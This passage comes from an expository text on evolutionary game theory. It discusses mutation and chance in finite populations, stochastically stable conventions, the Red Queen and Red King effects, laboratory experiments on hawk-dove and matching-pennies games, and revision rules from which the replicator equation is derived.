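With a different pattern of mutation, the populations settle slightly off the Nash equilibrium. If $M=0.01$ again and 90 percent of mutants in both populations choose heads, the share playing heads settles at about 50.8 percent in the first population and 49.2 percent in the second.

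Low mutation rates are hard to detect in data. After two cycles at $M=0.01$, the swings are still 78 percent of their original size. Bauer and colleagues warn that a population on its way to equilibrium can look periodic when observed only briefly, especially if it is small enough for chance to matter.

Mutation has less effect where selection pushes the populations away from an even mixture of strategies. In a coordination game in which both sides earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, the even mixture has eigenvalues $\pm 1/2$. Mutation changes them to $-M\pm1/2$, so the mixture remains a saddle until $M$ exceeds 1/2. Above that rate, mutation rather than payoffs keeps the populations mixed. Three-player matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, has the same threshold because the largest real part of its eigenvalues at the even mixture is also 1/2. Below this threshold, the populations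 generally keep cycling, but their stays near the corners no longer lengthen without limit because mutation keeps restoring the rare strategies.

Bauer and colleagues look for equilibria that don't depend on the details of mutation. They call a Nash equilibrium a *mutation limit* if, for every choice of the fractions $c_{ih}$, some rest points approach it as $M$ shrinks to zero. It is an *attracting* mutation limit if those rest points are asymptotically stable once $M$ is small enough. Every strict equilibrium is attracting, and so is the equilibrium of matching pennies. An equilibrium that has an eigenvalue with positive real part is never attracting.

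In some games, no single equilibrium is a mutation limit. An example from Bauer and colleagues amounts to matching pennies with two versions of tails for the first player. At every Nash equilibrium, half of the first population shows heads, and the other half can be split between the two versions of tails in any proportion. Both versions earn the same, so selection never changes their ratio. If 30 percent of mutants adopt one version and 10 percent the other, the ratio settles at 3 to 1, however low the mutation rate. A different mutation pattern would give a different ratio, so only the whole set of equilibria is a mutation limit. Bauer and colleagues proved that every game with smoothly varying payoffs has at least one mutation limit, which may be a set of this kind. If the number of Nash equilibria is finite, at least one of them is a mutation limit by itself.

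### Chance in finite populations

A finite population can lose a strategy by chance, and without mutation it can't get the strategy back. Traulsen and colleagues also simulated two random processes in populations of $N$ individuals. They had derived the adjusted replicator equation from the *Moran process*, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness (a baseline plus the payoff), and the standard one from the *local update process*, in which individuals compare payoffs in pairs.

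Chance made little difference in the simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. The average deviation from the corresponding equation and the variance between runs both shrank in proportion to $1/N$.

In matching pennies, however, chance has a consistent direction. Recall that the product $V=x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is largest at the equilibrium. If one member of the first population switches, its share of heads changes by $\pm1/N$, and $x(1-x)$ changes by

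$$\pm\frac{1-2x}{N}-\frac{1}{N^2}.$$

The second part is a loss whichever way the individual switches. In a population of 100, for example, a move from 50 heads to either 49 or 51 lowers $x(1-x)$ from 0.25 to 0.2499. These losses drive the populations outward.

Under the local update process, the effects of selection on $V$ cancel between the two populations, as in the standard equation, leaving only the outward drift. Traulsen and colleagues found this drift at every finite population size, shrinking in proportion to $1/N$. The closed loops of the standard equation therefore exist only for infinite populations. The Moran process has both this random drift and the inward pull of the adjusted equation. The pull is stronger than the drift only above a critical population size, so smaller populations spiral outward until they lose a strategy. The critical size falls as selection becomes stronger.

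Chance can even carry a population away from a strict equilibrium. Biologists use *fixation* for the takeover of a population by the descendants of a single newcomer. If the other population uses one strategy throughout, the newcomer's fitness is a fixed multiple $R$ of the residents' fitness, and under the Moran process the probability of fixation is

$$\frac{1-1/R}{1-1/R^{N}}.$$

Suppose fitness is 1 plus one hundredth of the payoff, and a hawk appears in a population of doves whose opponents are all hawks. The hawk earns 0 and the doves earn 3, so $R=1/1.03$. The hawk's descendants take over with a probability of about 1 in 600 in a population of 100, and about 1 in 12,000 in a population of 200. Any finite population can escape a strict equilibrium, but the probability falls exponentially with population size.

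If mutation keeps introducing mutants, the populations move between equilibria indefinitely, and the equilibria can be compared by how often the populations visit them. Ohtsuki (2010), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of bimatrix games*, derived the long-run distribution of strategies for any bimatrix game under a Moran process with mutation and weak selection. This distribution gives a criterion for choosing between equilibria. Ohtsuki and Sekiguchi (2017), in *Fixation probabilities of strategies for bimatrix games in finite populations*, later studied fixation.

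### Conventions and rare mistakes

Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* states that, over any fixed period, a large population stays close to the path that its deterministic equation predicts. Over much longer periods, an unlikely series of mistakes can move a society from one equilibrium to another. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies people who repeatedly play a coordination game with changing partners. They choose the best reply to what they know of past play, but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become very rare, one equilibrium typically prevails almost all of the time, and Young calls this equilibrium *stochastically stable*.

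Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, applies this idea to populations with separate roles. In one example, women and men bargain over property in marriage. Each partner proposes an arrangement, and if the proposals differ, both get nothing. If they agree, the payoffs are:

| Arrangement | Woman's payoff | Man's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| the woman owns everything | 5 | 1 |
| joint ownership | 3 | 3 |
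| the man owns everything | 1 | 5 |

Each arrangement is a strict equilibrium, so all three would last forever if nobody made mistakes. Suppose the man owns everything by convention, but a share $p$ of men mistakenly propose joint ownership. A woman then expects $3p$ from proposing joint ownership and $1-p$ from following the convention. Once $p$ exceeds 1/4, women do better proposing joint ownership, and men then do better agreeing to it.

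The same calculation for the other changes gives thresholds of 3/8 for leaving joint ownership and 1/6 for a direct change from one kind of sole ownership to the other. In a society with 24 women and 24 men, the numbers of mistakes are:

- 4 to replace one kind of sole ownership with the other,
- 6 to replace either kind with joint ownership,
- 9 to replace joint ownership with either kind.

For each convention, Young finds the set of routes leading to it from the other two that requires the fewest mistakes in total. Joint ownership needs 10, because 4 mistakes can turn one kind of sole ownership into the other, and 6 more can turn that one into joint ownership. Each kind of sole ownership needs 13. The convention with the smallest total is stochastically stable, so joint ownership prevails in the long run. Because the totals differ by three, making already rare mistakes ten times rarer makes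 each kind of sole ownership about a thousand times rarer relative to joint ownership.

Young proves more generally that the stochastically stable convention is efficient, meaning that no other convention is better for every class, and that it comes close to maximizing the payoff of the worst-off class. Each class's payoff is measured here as a fraction of the most it could get under any convention. In the example, the worst-off class gets 3/5 of its maximum under joint ownership and 1/5 under the other conventions. No one in the model cares about fairness, but an unequal convention is fragile because its worst-off class has little to lose by trying something else.

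But the long run can be very long. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is random, with each arrangement equally likely, and that nobody sticks to an earlier choice out of inertia. The probability that six of the 24 men propose joint ownership by mistake in the same period is then about 2 in 10 billion. For most societies, history would therefore be a better guide to the convention than stochastic stability. In another survey, Sandholm argues that predictions based on stochastic stability are credible only in models of local interaction, where people deal mainly with their neighbours. In these models, a few mistakes in one place can start a change that spreads.

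The result also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In the example, men end male ownership by making proposals that go against their own interests. If people deviated only towards arrangements that would benefit them, 15 of the 24 women would have to propose joint ownership before men gave way. Joint ownership would still win, but with totals of 30 and 33 mistakes. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports experiments suggesting that people do deviate in this self-interested way, and that their deviations also depend on what is at stake. On this evidence, the paper predicts that an egalitarian division is the most likely long-run norm.

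### Unequal speeds in conflict

Parasites often have much shorter generations than their hosts, which should help them in an arms race. Biologists call an advantage from evolving fast the *Red Queen effect*, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

Under the standard replicator equation, a population gains no lasting advantage in matching pennies by adjusting faster. If one population adjusts eight times as fast as the other, the loops change shape but remain closed. Both populations' payoffs still average zero over a loop, for the same reason as at equal speeds.

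Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) find in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that speed does help. They use a Moran process with mutations so rare that each population nearly always has a single strategy. The losing population can't respond until a suitable mutant appears and takes over. If both populations are the same size and under equally strong selection, but mutants arise twice as often in one, that population spends up to twice as much time winning as losing. Shorter generations have the same effect as more frequent mutation in this model. Larger populations and stronger selection also help, because favourable mutants then take over more reliably.

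### When slow evolution pays

In hawk-dove contests between two populations, each side prefers the outcome in which it plays hawk and the other plays dove. Suppose that the second population evolves $\rho$ times as fast as the first:

$$\dot s = s(1-s)(6-9r),\qquad \dot r = \rho\,r(1-r)(6-9s).$$

The factor $\rho$ doesn't affect where the speeds are zero, so the equilibria are the same for every $\rho$. The mixture of two thirds hawk remains a saddle, with eigenvalues $\pm2\sqrt{\rho}$, and the two outcomes with all hawks on one side and all doves on the other remain stable. What moves is the boundary between their basins. It is the diagonal when $\rho=1$, and in general it is the curve

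$$\left[\tfrac{27}{4}s^2(1-s)\right]^{\rho}=\tfrac{27}{4}r^2(1-r)$$

on which both hawk shares are above 2/3 or both are below it.

If one population starts above two thirds hawks and the other below, the first becomes all hawks whatever the speeds. Speed matters when both start on the same side:

- If both start below two thirds, hawks spread in both populations. The faster one is likely to pass two thirds first, which makes dove the better strategy in the slower one.
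- If both start above two thirds, doves spread in both. The faster population is then likely to fall below two thirds first, and it ends up as the doves.

Speed is an advantage overall, because the states with both shares below two thirds fill 4/9 of the square, while those with both above fill only 1/9. A population that evolves eight times as fast as the other becomes the hawks from about 60 percent of the starting states, compared with 50 percent at equal speeds. An infinitely fast population would reach its best reply before the slow one moved. Hawk is the best reply whenever the slow population starts below two thirds hawks, so this share of starting states can't exceed 2/3.

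In other games, the slower side has the advantage. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) named this phenomenon and studied it in *mutualism*, in which two species benefit each other but may have conflicting interests in how the benefit is shared. A companion article with the same title found that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share, and that population structure increases its advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution commits a species to its threats. Because it can't change quickly, its partner makes the concessions.

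*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes the original example. A member of one species meets a member of the other, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both receive 2, and the generous ones share a cost of 1. Each species does best when it is selfish and the other is generous. At the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of each species are generous. The equations are the same as in the standard hawk-dove example, with "generous" in place of "hawk", except for the overall speed. So when one species evolves eight times as fast as the other, it becomes the generous one from about 60 percent of starting states, which gives the slower species the higher payoff.

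The two examples differ in how common the preferred strategy is at the mixed equilibrium. In symmetric games of this type, the faster population gains if more than half of the individuals use the preferred strategy there, and the slower population gains if fewer than half do. In hawk-dove contests, the share of hawks at the mixed equilibrium is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury, so the slower population gains when the cost of injury is more than twice the value of the resource. More starting states then have too many hawks in both populations than too few in both, and when both have too many, the faster population loses because it switches towards dove first.

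All these percentages give equal weight to every starting state. If two species usually have few hawks when they first meet, evolving faster will help a species even when fights are very harmful.

### What reverses the effect

Larger groups can reverse the advantage. Gokhale and Traulsen consider groups of 20 in which one generous individual is still enough to produce the benefit for everyone. Each individual can probably rely on someone else to be generous, so only 6.3 percent are generous at the mixed equilibrium. Most starting states then favour the faster species.

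The two species can also face groups of different sizes. For example, a caterpillar that trades sugary secretions for protection may deal with many ants at once, while each ant deals with one caterpillar. In one of Gokhale and Traulsen's examples, each member of the faster species interacts with two members of the slower one. The faster species is then generous only if fewer than about 44 percent of the slower species are generous, instead of 67 percent. When the difference in speed is very large, the slower species gets the better deal from only 44 percent of starting states, so it has lost its advantage.

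*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) adds a collective reward whose size depends on the number of cooperators. A large enough reward raises the share of cooperators at the mixed equilibrium above one half, and the advantage passes from the faster species to the slower one. Unequal rewards or group sizes can give one species an advantage even when both evolve at the same speed.

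Time can reverse the effect as well. Veller and colleagues studied games in which the two populations earn 2 and 1 when one of them gets its preferred arrangement, 0 each if both insist and $k$ each if both yield. "Insist" corresponds to hawk, and its share at the mixture is $(2-k)/(3-k)$, which falls below one half when $k$ exceeds 1. In the short run, finite populations behaved much like the replicator equation. In the long run, they occasionally left one equilibrium for the other, and the advantage changed sides:

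| Share that insists at the mixture | Short-run advantage | Long-run advantage |
|---|---|---|
| above one half | larger or more strongly selected population | smaller or more weakly selected population |
| below one half | smaller or more weakly selected population | larger or more strongly selected population |

The fixation probabilities for the standard hawk-dove example show why. If the populations have 100 and 200 members, hawks replace doves in the smaller population about ten times as often as in the larger one, even though the larger one produces twice as many mutants. The outcome in which the smaller population plays dove therefore ends sooner. With the same weak selection as before and very rare mutation, the smaller population plays hawk against doves for nearly five times as long as it plays dove against hawks.

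Shorter generations and more frequent mutation don't have this effect. When mutants arise more often in one population, that population is more often the one that moves into an equilibrium, but also more often the one that leaves. Veller and colleagues proved that the two effects cancel exactly when mutation is very rare and the populations have equal sizes and equally strong selection. Small differences in the strength of selection, however, have a large effect. With 100 individuals in each population and $k=1.5$, increasing the strength of selection in one population from 0.15 to 0.16 raised the ratio of time in its preferred equilibrium to time in the other by 35 percent. With $k=0.8$, the same change reduced the ratio by 30 percent.

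The result that applies depends on how long the populations interact. In simulations with 50 individuals on each side, the populations reached their long-run behavior after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. Under strong selection, this time grows exponentially with population size, so large populations may never leave the first equilibrium they reach.

Natural selection need not produce slow evolution, even where it benefits a population. Veller and colleagues point out that individuals with shorter generations might still spread within the population. Slow evolution would then resemble a public good, because no individual has a reason to supply it even though everyone benefits. They expect slow evolution to arise more readily if a species lives in many isolated groups, because the groups that do best send out the most migrants.

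## Do people in laboratory populations behave as the theory predicts?

Hawk-dove contests allow a sharp test of the theory because the same payoffs should produce different outcomes in one population and in two. A single population should settle into a stable mixture of hawks and doves, whereas if two populations play each other, one should become all hawks and the other all doves. Participants repeatedly choose a strategy and earn money according to their payoffs, so the experiments test the theory as an account of learning and imitation rather than reproduction and survival.

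### Early experiments

*Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (Friedman, 1996) reported on 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. In Oprea and colleagues' summary of the hawk-dove results, a single population came within two players of the mixture in almost seven eighths of cases. Two populations came within one player of the predicted split in only 14 percent of cases, and in 81 percent they stayed within two players of the mixture, although the theory predicts that they would move away from it. The two-player criterion is loose, however. In a population of twelve, where the mixture has eight hawks, it accepts any number from six to ten.

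Each game lasted only 10 to 16 rounds, and everyone chose at the same time. Oprea and colleagues object that the theory describes long-run behavior among individuals who revise their choices at different times. Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, found some support for this objection in more than 300 such runs. In coordination games, play sometimes seemed to settle at an unstable mixture, but their graphs suggest that many of these populations were slowly leaving it. Van Huyck and coauthors ran a game resembling hawk-dove for up to 70 rounds, but still found no convergence with one population and only weak evidence of it with two.

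Group size also matters. Friedman found that players in groups of fewer than six more often gave up some of their own payoff to benefit the group. Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, observed pairs who alternated between the two players' preferred outcomes in a game like the choice between opera and movies. Evolutionary models leave out such arrangements because they assume that nobody can influence the whole population.

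### One population against two

Oprea and colleagues had people play the standard hawk-dove example in continuous time. Seven of their eight sessions had 12 participants and one had 10. Each session consisted of 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave each player a random initial strategy, and players could then switch whenever they liked while their payoffs accumulated.

In ten of the periods, each player faced all the others, as in a single population. In the other ten, the players were split into two populations of equal size, and each faced only players in the other population. Half of the sessions began with one population and half with two. The instructions described both arrangements, but nobody told the players which was in force or when it changed, and the screen gave no obvious clue, so they could not deliberately coordinate on the change and could respond only to what they saw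 and earned.

The table compares the predictions with the estimated values at the end of a period:

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks among all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Separation (gap between the two groups' hawk shares) | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency (total payoff relative to the maximum) | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
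| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Even with one population, the theory predicts some separation, because two groups of six differ by chance. If every player is a hawk with probability 2/3, the gap between the groups' shares of hawks averages 21 percentage points.

The one-population predictions were almost exactly right. With two populations, all four measures moved in the predicted direction, but not as far as predicted. The averages imply about 88 percent hawks in one population and 28 percent in the other, so roughly one player in the first and one or two in the second deviated from the predicted split. Separation and efficiency were still rising when the periods ended, so even two minutes may have been too short. The result is convincing because the same two groups behaved like each other under one arrangement and differently under the other, regardless of which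 came first.

The players' incentives help explain why the hawkish populations came closer to the prediction. Switching away from the complete split lowers a player's payoff by 6 in the hawk population but by only 3 in the dove population. In the experiment, too, the incentive to play the better strategy was larger in the hawkish population, and it grew during the period. The share of players using the better strategy rose from about 50 to about 80 percent with two populations, but stayed near 60 percent with one. With one population, however, the two strategies soon had almost the same payoff, so mistakes made very little difference to what a player earned.

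Because the initial strategies were random, the experiment also tested the basins of attraction. If one population starts above two thirds hawks and the other below, every monotone dynamics leads to the split in which the first population plays hawk. The previous period's split returned in 17 of 19 cases when such a start favoured it, and in 9 of 20 when the start favoured the opposite split. The starting state clearly mattered, but under monotone dynamics the old split would never have returned in the second group. Players may have remembered their earlier roles, or one population may have contained more aggressive people. When both populations started on the same side of two thirds, Oprea and colleagues found no effect of the starting state.

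Behavior also departed from the theory in the first seconds. With two populations, the overall share of hawks jumped from one half to two thirds or more, and began to fall only after 10 to 15 seconds. The jump was largest in the later periods, when players had already experienced the split and could have returned to it directly. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the populations fought a brief "vendetta" over which of them would get the better role. The replicator equation can't represent such a fight because its individuals don't look ahead.

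Later evidence suggests that the split does not always occur. *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) tested Chicken, another name for the hawk-dove game. Average play was close to the split in some treatments, but in others the players colluded.

### Coupled populations

Benndorf and colleagues tested their coupled model in 2016 with the same payoffs. In six sessions, 144 people played in two populations of 12, and every session included all six values of the coupling parameter κ, in varying order. The computer formed new populations for each value, and play then lasted 210 seconds. The screen showed two payoff tables, one for meetings within the player's own population and one for meetings with the other, along with the share of hawks in each population. Separation here is again the difference between the two hawk shares, averaged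 over the last 60 seconds:

| κ | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | between 0 and 0.13 in every session |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the other |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

As predicted, a moderate number of meetings with the other population did not disturb the mixture. The change to separation came roughly where predicted, but it was more gradual than the theory implies. The differences between κ = 0.4 and 0.6, and between 0.6 and 0.8, both had a *p*-value of 0.031. This is the lowest value the test can give with six sessions, and it occurs only when separation increases in every session. The evidence for the hybrid state, in which one population is all hawks and the other is one sixth hawks, is much weaker, because half of the sessions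 at κ = 0.6 looked more like the ordinary mixture.

At κ = 1, separation was closer to complete than in the experiment of Oprea and colleagues. The longer periods may have helped, though the populations were also twice as large. The dovish population again deviated more. The hawkish population had over 99 percent hawks in five sessions and 96 percent in the sixth, while almost 20 percent of the dovish population played hawk in several sessions. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as resistance by players who saw that their population was heading for the worse outcome. At κ = 0.8, the populations did exchange roles several times in some sessions. But a mistake also lowers a player's payoff less in the dovish population, which can explain part of the pattern without strategic behavior.

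Martínez Martínez tested whether noisy choices could explain the deviations. In this *logit* model, a player who revises chooses hawk with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is the payoff advantage of hawk and $\beta$ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At two thirds hawks, $d$ is zero and a revising player chooses each strategy half of the time. The hawk share therefore falls until hawk has enough of an advantage to keep it steady. Noise also weakens separation, because some players keep choosing the worse strategy. The data agreed with both effects. For κ up to 0.4 the share of hawks averaged 58 percent instead of 67, and at κ = 0.6 the average separation was 0.29 instead of 0.83.

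Noise of one constant strength can't explain the sizes of all these effects. Martínez Martínez's best single estimate for all the data, $\beta = 2.51$, gives a separation of about 0.29 at κ = 0.6, as observed. But it also gives 64 percent hawks in the mixture, and at κ = 1 fewer than one hawk per thousand members of the dovish population. A share of 58 percent would require $\beta$ to be about 0.45, and with that much noise the mixture would remain stable even at κ = 1, where the populations separated. Oprea and colleagues used the same payoffs and did not find too few hawks in their single population.

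In 2021, Benndorf and colleagues extended the test to 48 variants of coupled two-strategy games, including different games within and between populations. Behaviour largely agreed with the replicator equation but deviated systematically, settling further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were closer to zero. This may be because mistakes push a population further from a state to which it returns slowly. The 2016 results fit this pattern, since the slowest rate of return to the predicted outcome is 0.5 for κ = 0.6 and 3 for κ = 1. An equilibrium that is only narrowly stable by the linear test may therefore be a poor prediction of what people do.

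### Cycles between two populations

Games like matching pennies have no strict equilibrium for the populations to converge to, so they test a different prediction. Bouchez and Friedman show four ten-round runs of a game between buyers and sellers. In the first run, the populations seemed to spiral away from the equilibrium, and in the second they circled it twice. In the third, where each player met one random opponent per round, they drifted weakly towards it at best, and in the fourth they may have been spiralling in. Since small changes in the dynamics can turn closed loops into spirals in either direction, ten rounds are too few to tell which kind of motion would have lasted.

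A larger data set comes from Selten and Chmura, who collected it to compare equilibrium concepts. They had 864 people play twelve games similar to matching pennies. Each of the 108 groups had two populations of four, whose members played 200 rounds against random opponents from the other population. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) uses these data to compare the cycles with the standard and adjusted replicator equations. The comparison is difficult because a single switch in a population of four changes a strategy's share by 25 percentage points. The frequency of a cycle also doesn't show whether the cycle will last, and the two equations make different predictions about that.

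Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, varied the strength of the forces that should drive populations apart. Ten attackers each chose which of two targets to attack, and ten defenders chose which to defend. Attackers wanted to avoid defenders, and defenders wanted to meet attackers, as in matching pennies. In two of the three treatments, players also earned more if they chose the same target as others in their own population. Each treatment had 40 participants in two sessions, with eight periods of 40 seconds. Players could change strategy continuously and choose any mixture of the two targets.

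The only Nash equilibrium is an even split in both populations, whatever the reward for coordination. A small reward is enough to make this equilibrium unstable under the replicator equation, and a static test of evolutionary stability likewise puts the weak and strong treatments in the same class. The speed of the instability differs greatly, however. If the reward for full coordination is $C$, small deviations grow at rate $C/2$, which is 0.1 in the weak treatment and 1.2 in the strong one. Stephenson tested three other dynamics, all of which predict wider cycles when the reward is stronger:

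| Reward for coordination | Average distance from equilibrium | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.067 | 0.84 |
| weak | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| strong | 0.226 | 0.94 |

The distance is measured on a square whose axes are the two populations' shares, and the corners are about 0.71 from the equilibrium. The rotation index is 1 if the populations always circle in the same direction and 0 if neither direction prevails. The populations circled in all three treatments, but the loops were much wider with a strong reward. A weak reward had no significant effect on the distance. These results are good evidence for dynamic models over a test that classifies equilibria only as stable or unstable.

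The small distances in the other treatments are weaker evidence for Nash equilibrium, because players who ignored their payoffs and chose evenly between the targets would also stay near an even split. Distinguishing the two explanations requires games in which the equilibrium is not an even split. *When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (Friedman and Zhao, 2021) used two such games. According to the version in Zhao's dissertation, an even split often predicted behaviour better than any equilibrium did. The Nash mixture was more useful when players faced the whole opposing population than when they met random individuals. Even so, a monotone model in which players respond to regret captured the pattern in the direction of the changes in every treatment.

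In one game resembling matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, Friedman and colleagues observed average play close to a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the unique Nash equilibrium, although the players had no outside signal to coordinate them. Their result does not extend to every game with cycles, because under the replicator equation average play in matching pennies should equal the Nash equilibrium.

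Experiments with a single population have produced cycles. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins studied three versions of the game in continuous time, one with a stable equilibrium and two with unstable ones. Stephenson notes that they observed cycles in all three. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) also reports cycles in a game with separate rounds and random pairs, so continuous time is not essential. The frequency of these cycles was not sensitive to the size of the payoffs. The replicator equation predicts cycles too, but faster ones when payoff differences are larger, so people can cycle without following it.

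### What the players could see

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, object that both continuous-time hawk-dove experiments favoured monotone dynamics, because the screens gave players exact information about each strategy's payoff. Players saw the payoff table and their opponents' current choices. Their payoffs were also averaged over everyone they faced, so a good strategy never did badly because of an unlucky match. Buyers and sellers outside a laboratory rarely know this much about the other side of the market.

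Stephenson's screen showed the current payoff of both strategies and hid what the other players were doing. Many players switched to the worse strategy, even though the display should have made it easy to choose the better one. Arigapudi and colleagues put the share at 10 to 20 percent of subjects. With the noise that Stephenson estimated from these choices, the logit model correctly predicts that play stays much further from equilibrium when the reward for coordination is strong. However, it predicts a distance of 0.41, while the observed distance was 0.23.

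Such mistakes can be consistent with monotone dynamics, which require only that the better strategy gain share overall. Stephenson tested a stricter condition, that no individual ever switches to a worse strategy. Suppose that in each unit of time 20 percent of those using the worse strategy switch to the better one, and 10 percent switch the other way. If 60 percent of the population already uses the better strategy, 8 percent of the population switches to it and 6 percent leaves it, so its share rises. If 70 percent uses it, 6 percent switches to it and 7 percent leaves it, so its share falls. Such mistakes can leave some hawks in a population where dove earns more, while the two populations still move apart.

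A lack of information could have a larger effect than occasional mistakes. Bouchez and Friedman report treatments in which players saw only their own past choices and payoffs, and others in which they also saw the opposing population's past choices. Behaviour settled faster when players had the fuller history, and when they faced everyone instead of one random opponent. The early two-population results may therefore be due to runs that were too short or to many players knowing too little. Oprea and colleagues lengthened play and provided more information at the same time, so we can't tell from their success which change mattered.

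Arigapudi and colleagues propose a hawk-dove experiment in which each person sees only their own opponent's behaviour. They predict that the two populations would tend to stay mixed if the value of the resource is not too far below the cost of injury, because people would judge a whole population from a few encounters. No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction. A good test would also need to run for a long time, since an unstable mixture can look stable for a dozen rounds.

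## How do the results depend on how individuals choose?

*Bounded rationality* means choice with limited information, memory or accuracy. When the replicator equation describes people, it is a model of bounded rationality, because they can follow it without knowing the payoff table, remembering past rounds or working out a best reply. Under some equally simple rules, two populations that play hawk-dove against each other both settle into a mixture of hawks and doves, contrary to the well-known prediction that one becomes all hawks and the other all doves.

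A *revision rule* is the procedure by which an individual decides whether to change strategy and to which. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the rate at which users of strategy $i$ switch to strategy $j$, the share of strategy $i$ changes by the inflow minus the outflow:

$$\dot x_i=\sum_j x_j\rho_{ji}-x_i\sum_j\rho_{ij}.$$

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, use this form to compare the rules behind several well-known equations.

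### Copying someone who earned more

Suppose that each individual now and then looks at a random member of its own population. If the other member earned more, the individual copies that member's strategy with probability $\sigma$ times the difference in payoff. Between any two strategies $i$ and $j$, only users of the worse one switch, so the net flow from $j$ to $i$ is $\sigma x_ix_j(f_i-f_j)$, which is negative when $j$ is better. Adding up over all $j$ gives

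$$\dot x_i=\sigma x_i\sum_j x_j(f_i-f_j)=\sigma x_i(f_i-\bar f).$$

This is the replicator equation, and $\sigma$ sets its speed. With two populations, individuals copy members of their own population but get their payoffs from meetings with the other, which gives the two-population equations.

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) looked for rules that never lower an individual's expected payoff, whatever the probabilities behind the payoffs. Individuals remember nothing from earlier rounds, and each sees the strategy and latest payoff of one other person. Payoffs vary by chance within known limits. Under such a rule, an individual never switches to a strategy they have neither used nor seen in the current round, since it might be the worst one. The probability of switching from $i$ to $j$, minus the probability of switching from $j$ to $i$, must also be proportional to how much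 more $j$ earned than $i$. Among the rules that raise expected payoffs the most, there is only one under which individuals never copy someone who earned less. Under that rule, the probability of copying someone who earned more is the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference.

Hawk-dove contests show why it matters that the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference. Suppose each member of the first population meets one random member of the second, in which a share $r$ are hawks. A hawk gets 15 against a dove and 0 against a hawk, while a dove gets 9 against a dove and 3 against a hawk. If individuals copy anyone who earned more, doves copy every hawk that got 15, and hawks that got 0 copy every dove. Hawks then gain share only when $r$ is below 1/2, although hawk is the better strategy up to $r=2/3$. This happens because the rule ignores how much more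 the other individual earned. If the probability of copying is instead the payoff difference divided by 15, the net flow towards hawk is proportional to $6-9r$, as in the replicator equation.

The average motion is the same if people switch to the observed strategy with probability (15 − own payoff)/15, without seeing what others earn.

In Schlag's model everyone revises at once, so the shares change in jumps from one round to the next. The replicator equation therefore approximates a large population only over a limited number of rounds. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, each round near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by about 1.12, so the populations spiral outward. The closed loops appear only if a small fraction of each population revises at a time.

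Real people also do more than copy others. Schlag cites experiments by Malawski in which over 30 percent of players switched to a strategy other than the one they had just observed. A later informal look at the same data suggested that payoff differences did affect switching.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

The replicator equation can also describe how an individual learns without observing anyone else. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, derived it from a learning model that Bush and Mosteller published in the 1950s. In a simple version, a player chooses strategy $i$ with probability $x_i$, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After using strategy $i$ and earning $u$, the player raises $x_i$ by $\theta u(1-x_i)$ and lowers every other $x_j$ by $\theta u x_j$, where $\theta$ is a small step size. The higher the payoff, the more likely the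 player becomes to repeat the strategy.

The probability $x_i$ rises when the player uses $i$ and falls when the player uses anything else, so its expected change in one round is

$$\theta\Big[x_i(1-x_i)f_i-\sum_{j\neq i}x_jx_if_j\Big]=\theta x_i(f_i-\bar f).$$

As a player's learning steps become smaller and more frequent, chance averages out and the player's probabilities of using each strategy follow the replicator equation. Two such players, one in each role, follow the two-population version. If the steps have a fixed size, the probabilities eventually depart from the equation. A player who nearly always uses one strategy hardly ever tries the others, so chance can lock both players into single strategies, even in matching pennies.

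Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, studied whole populations of such learners and found that the replicator equation is only a special case. The reason is easy to see with two strategies. If a member uses hawk with probability $p$ and hawk's advantage is $d$, then $p$ changes at rate $p(1-p)d$. The population's average $\bar p$ changes at rate

$$\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\text{variance of } p\right]d.$$

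This is the replicator equation only if all members have the same $p$. The more their $p$ differs, the slower the population learns, and if each member has already settled on one strategy, the population doesn't learn at all.

### Newcomers who choose afresh

Many models instead have members leave at random, at rate 1, and newcomers replace them. The newcomers use some information about the other population to choose a strategy and then keep it. The equations also describe members who stay and occasionally reconsider. If $w(r)$ is the probability that a newcomer plays hawk when the other population's hawk share is $r$, then

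$$\dot s=w(r)-s,\qquad \dot r=w(s)-r.$$

The two populations have a common rest point where $w(p)=p$. The linear test there uses the matrix

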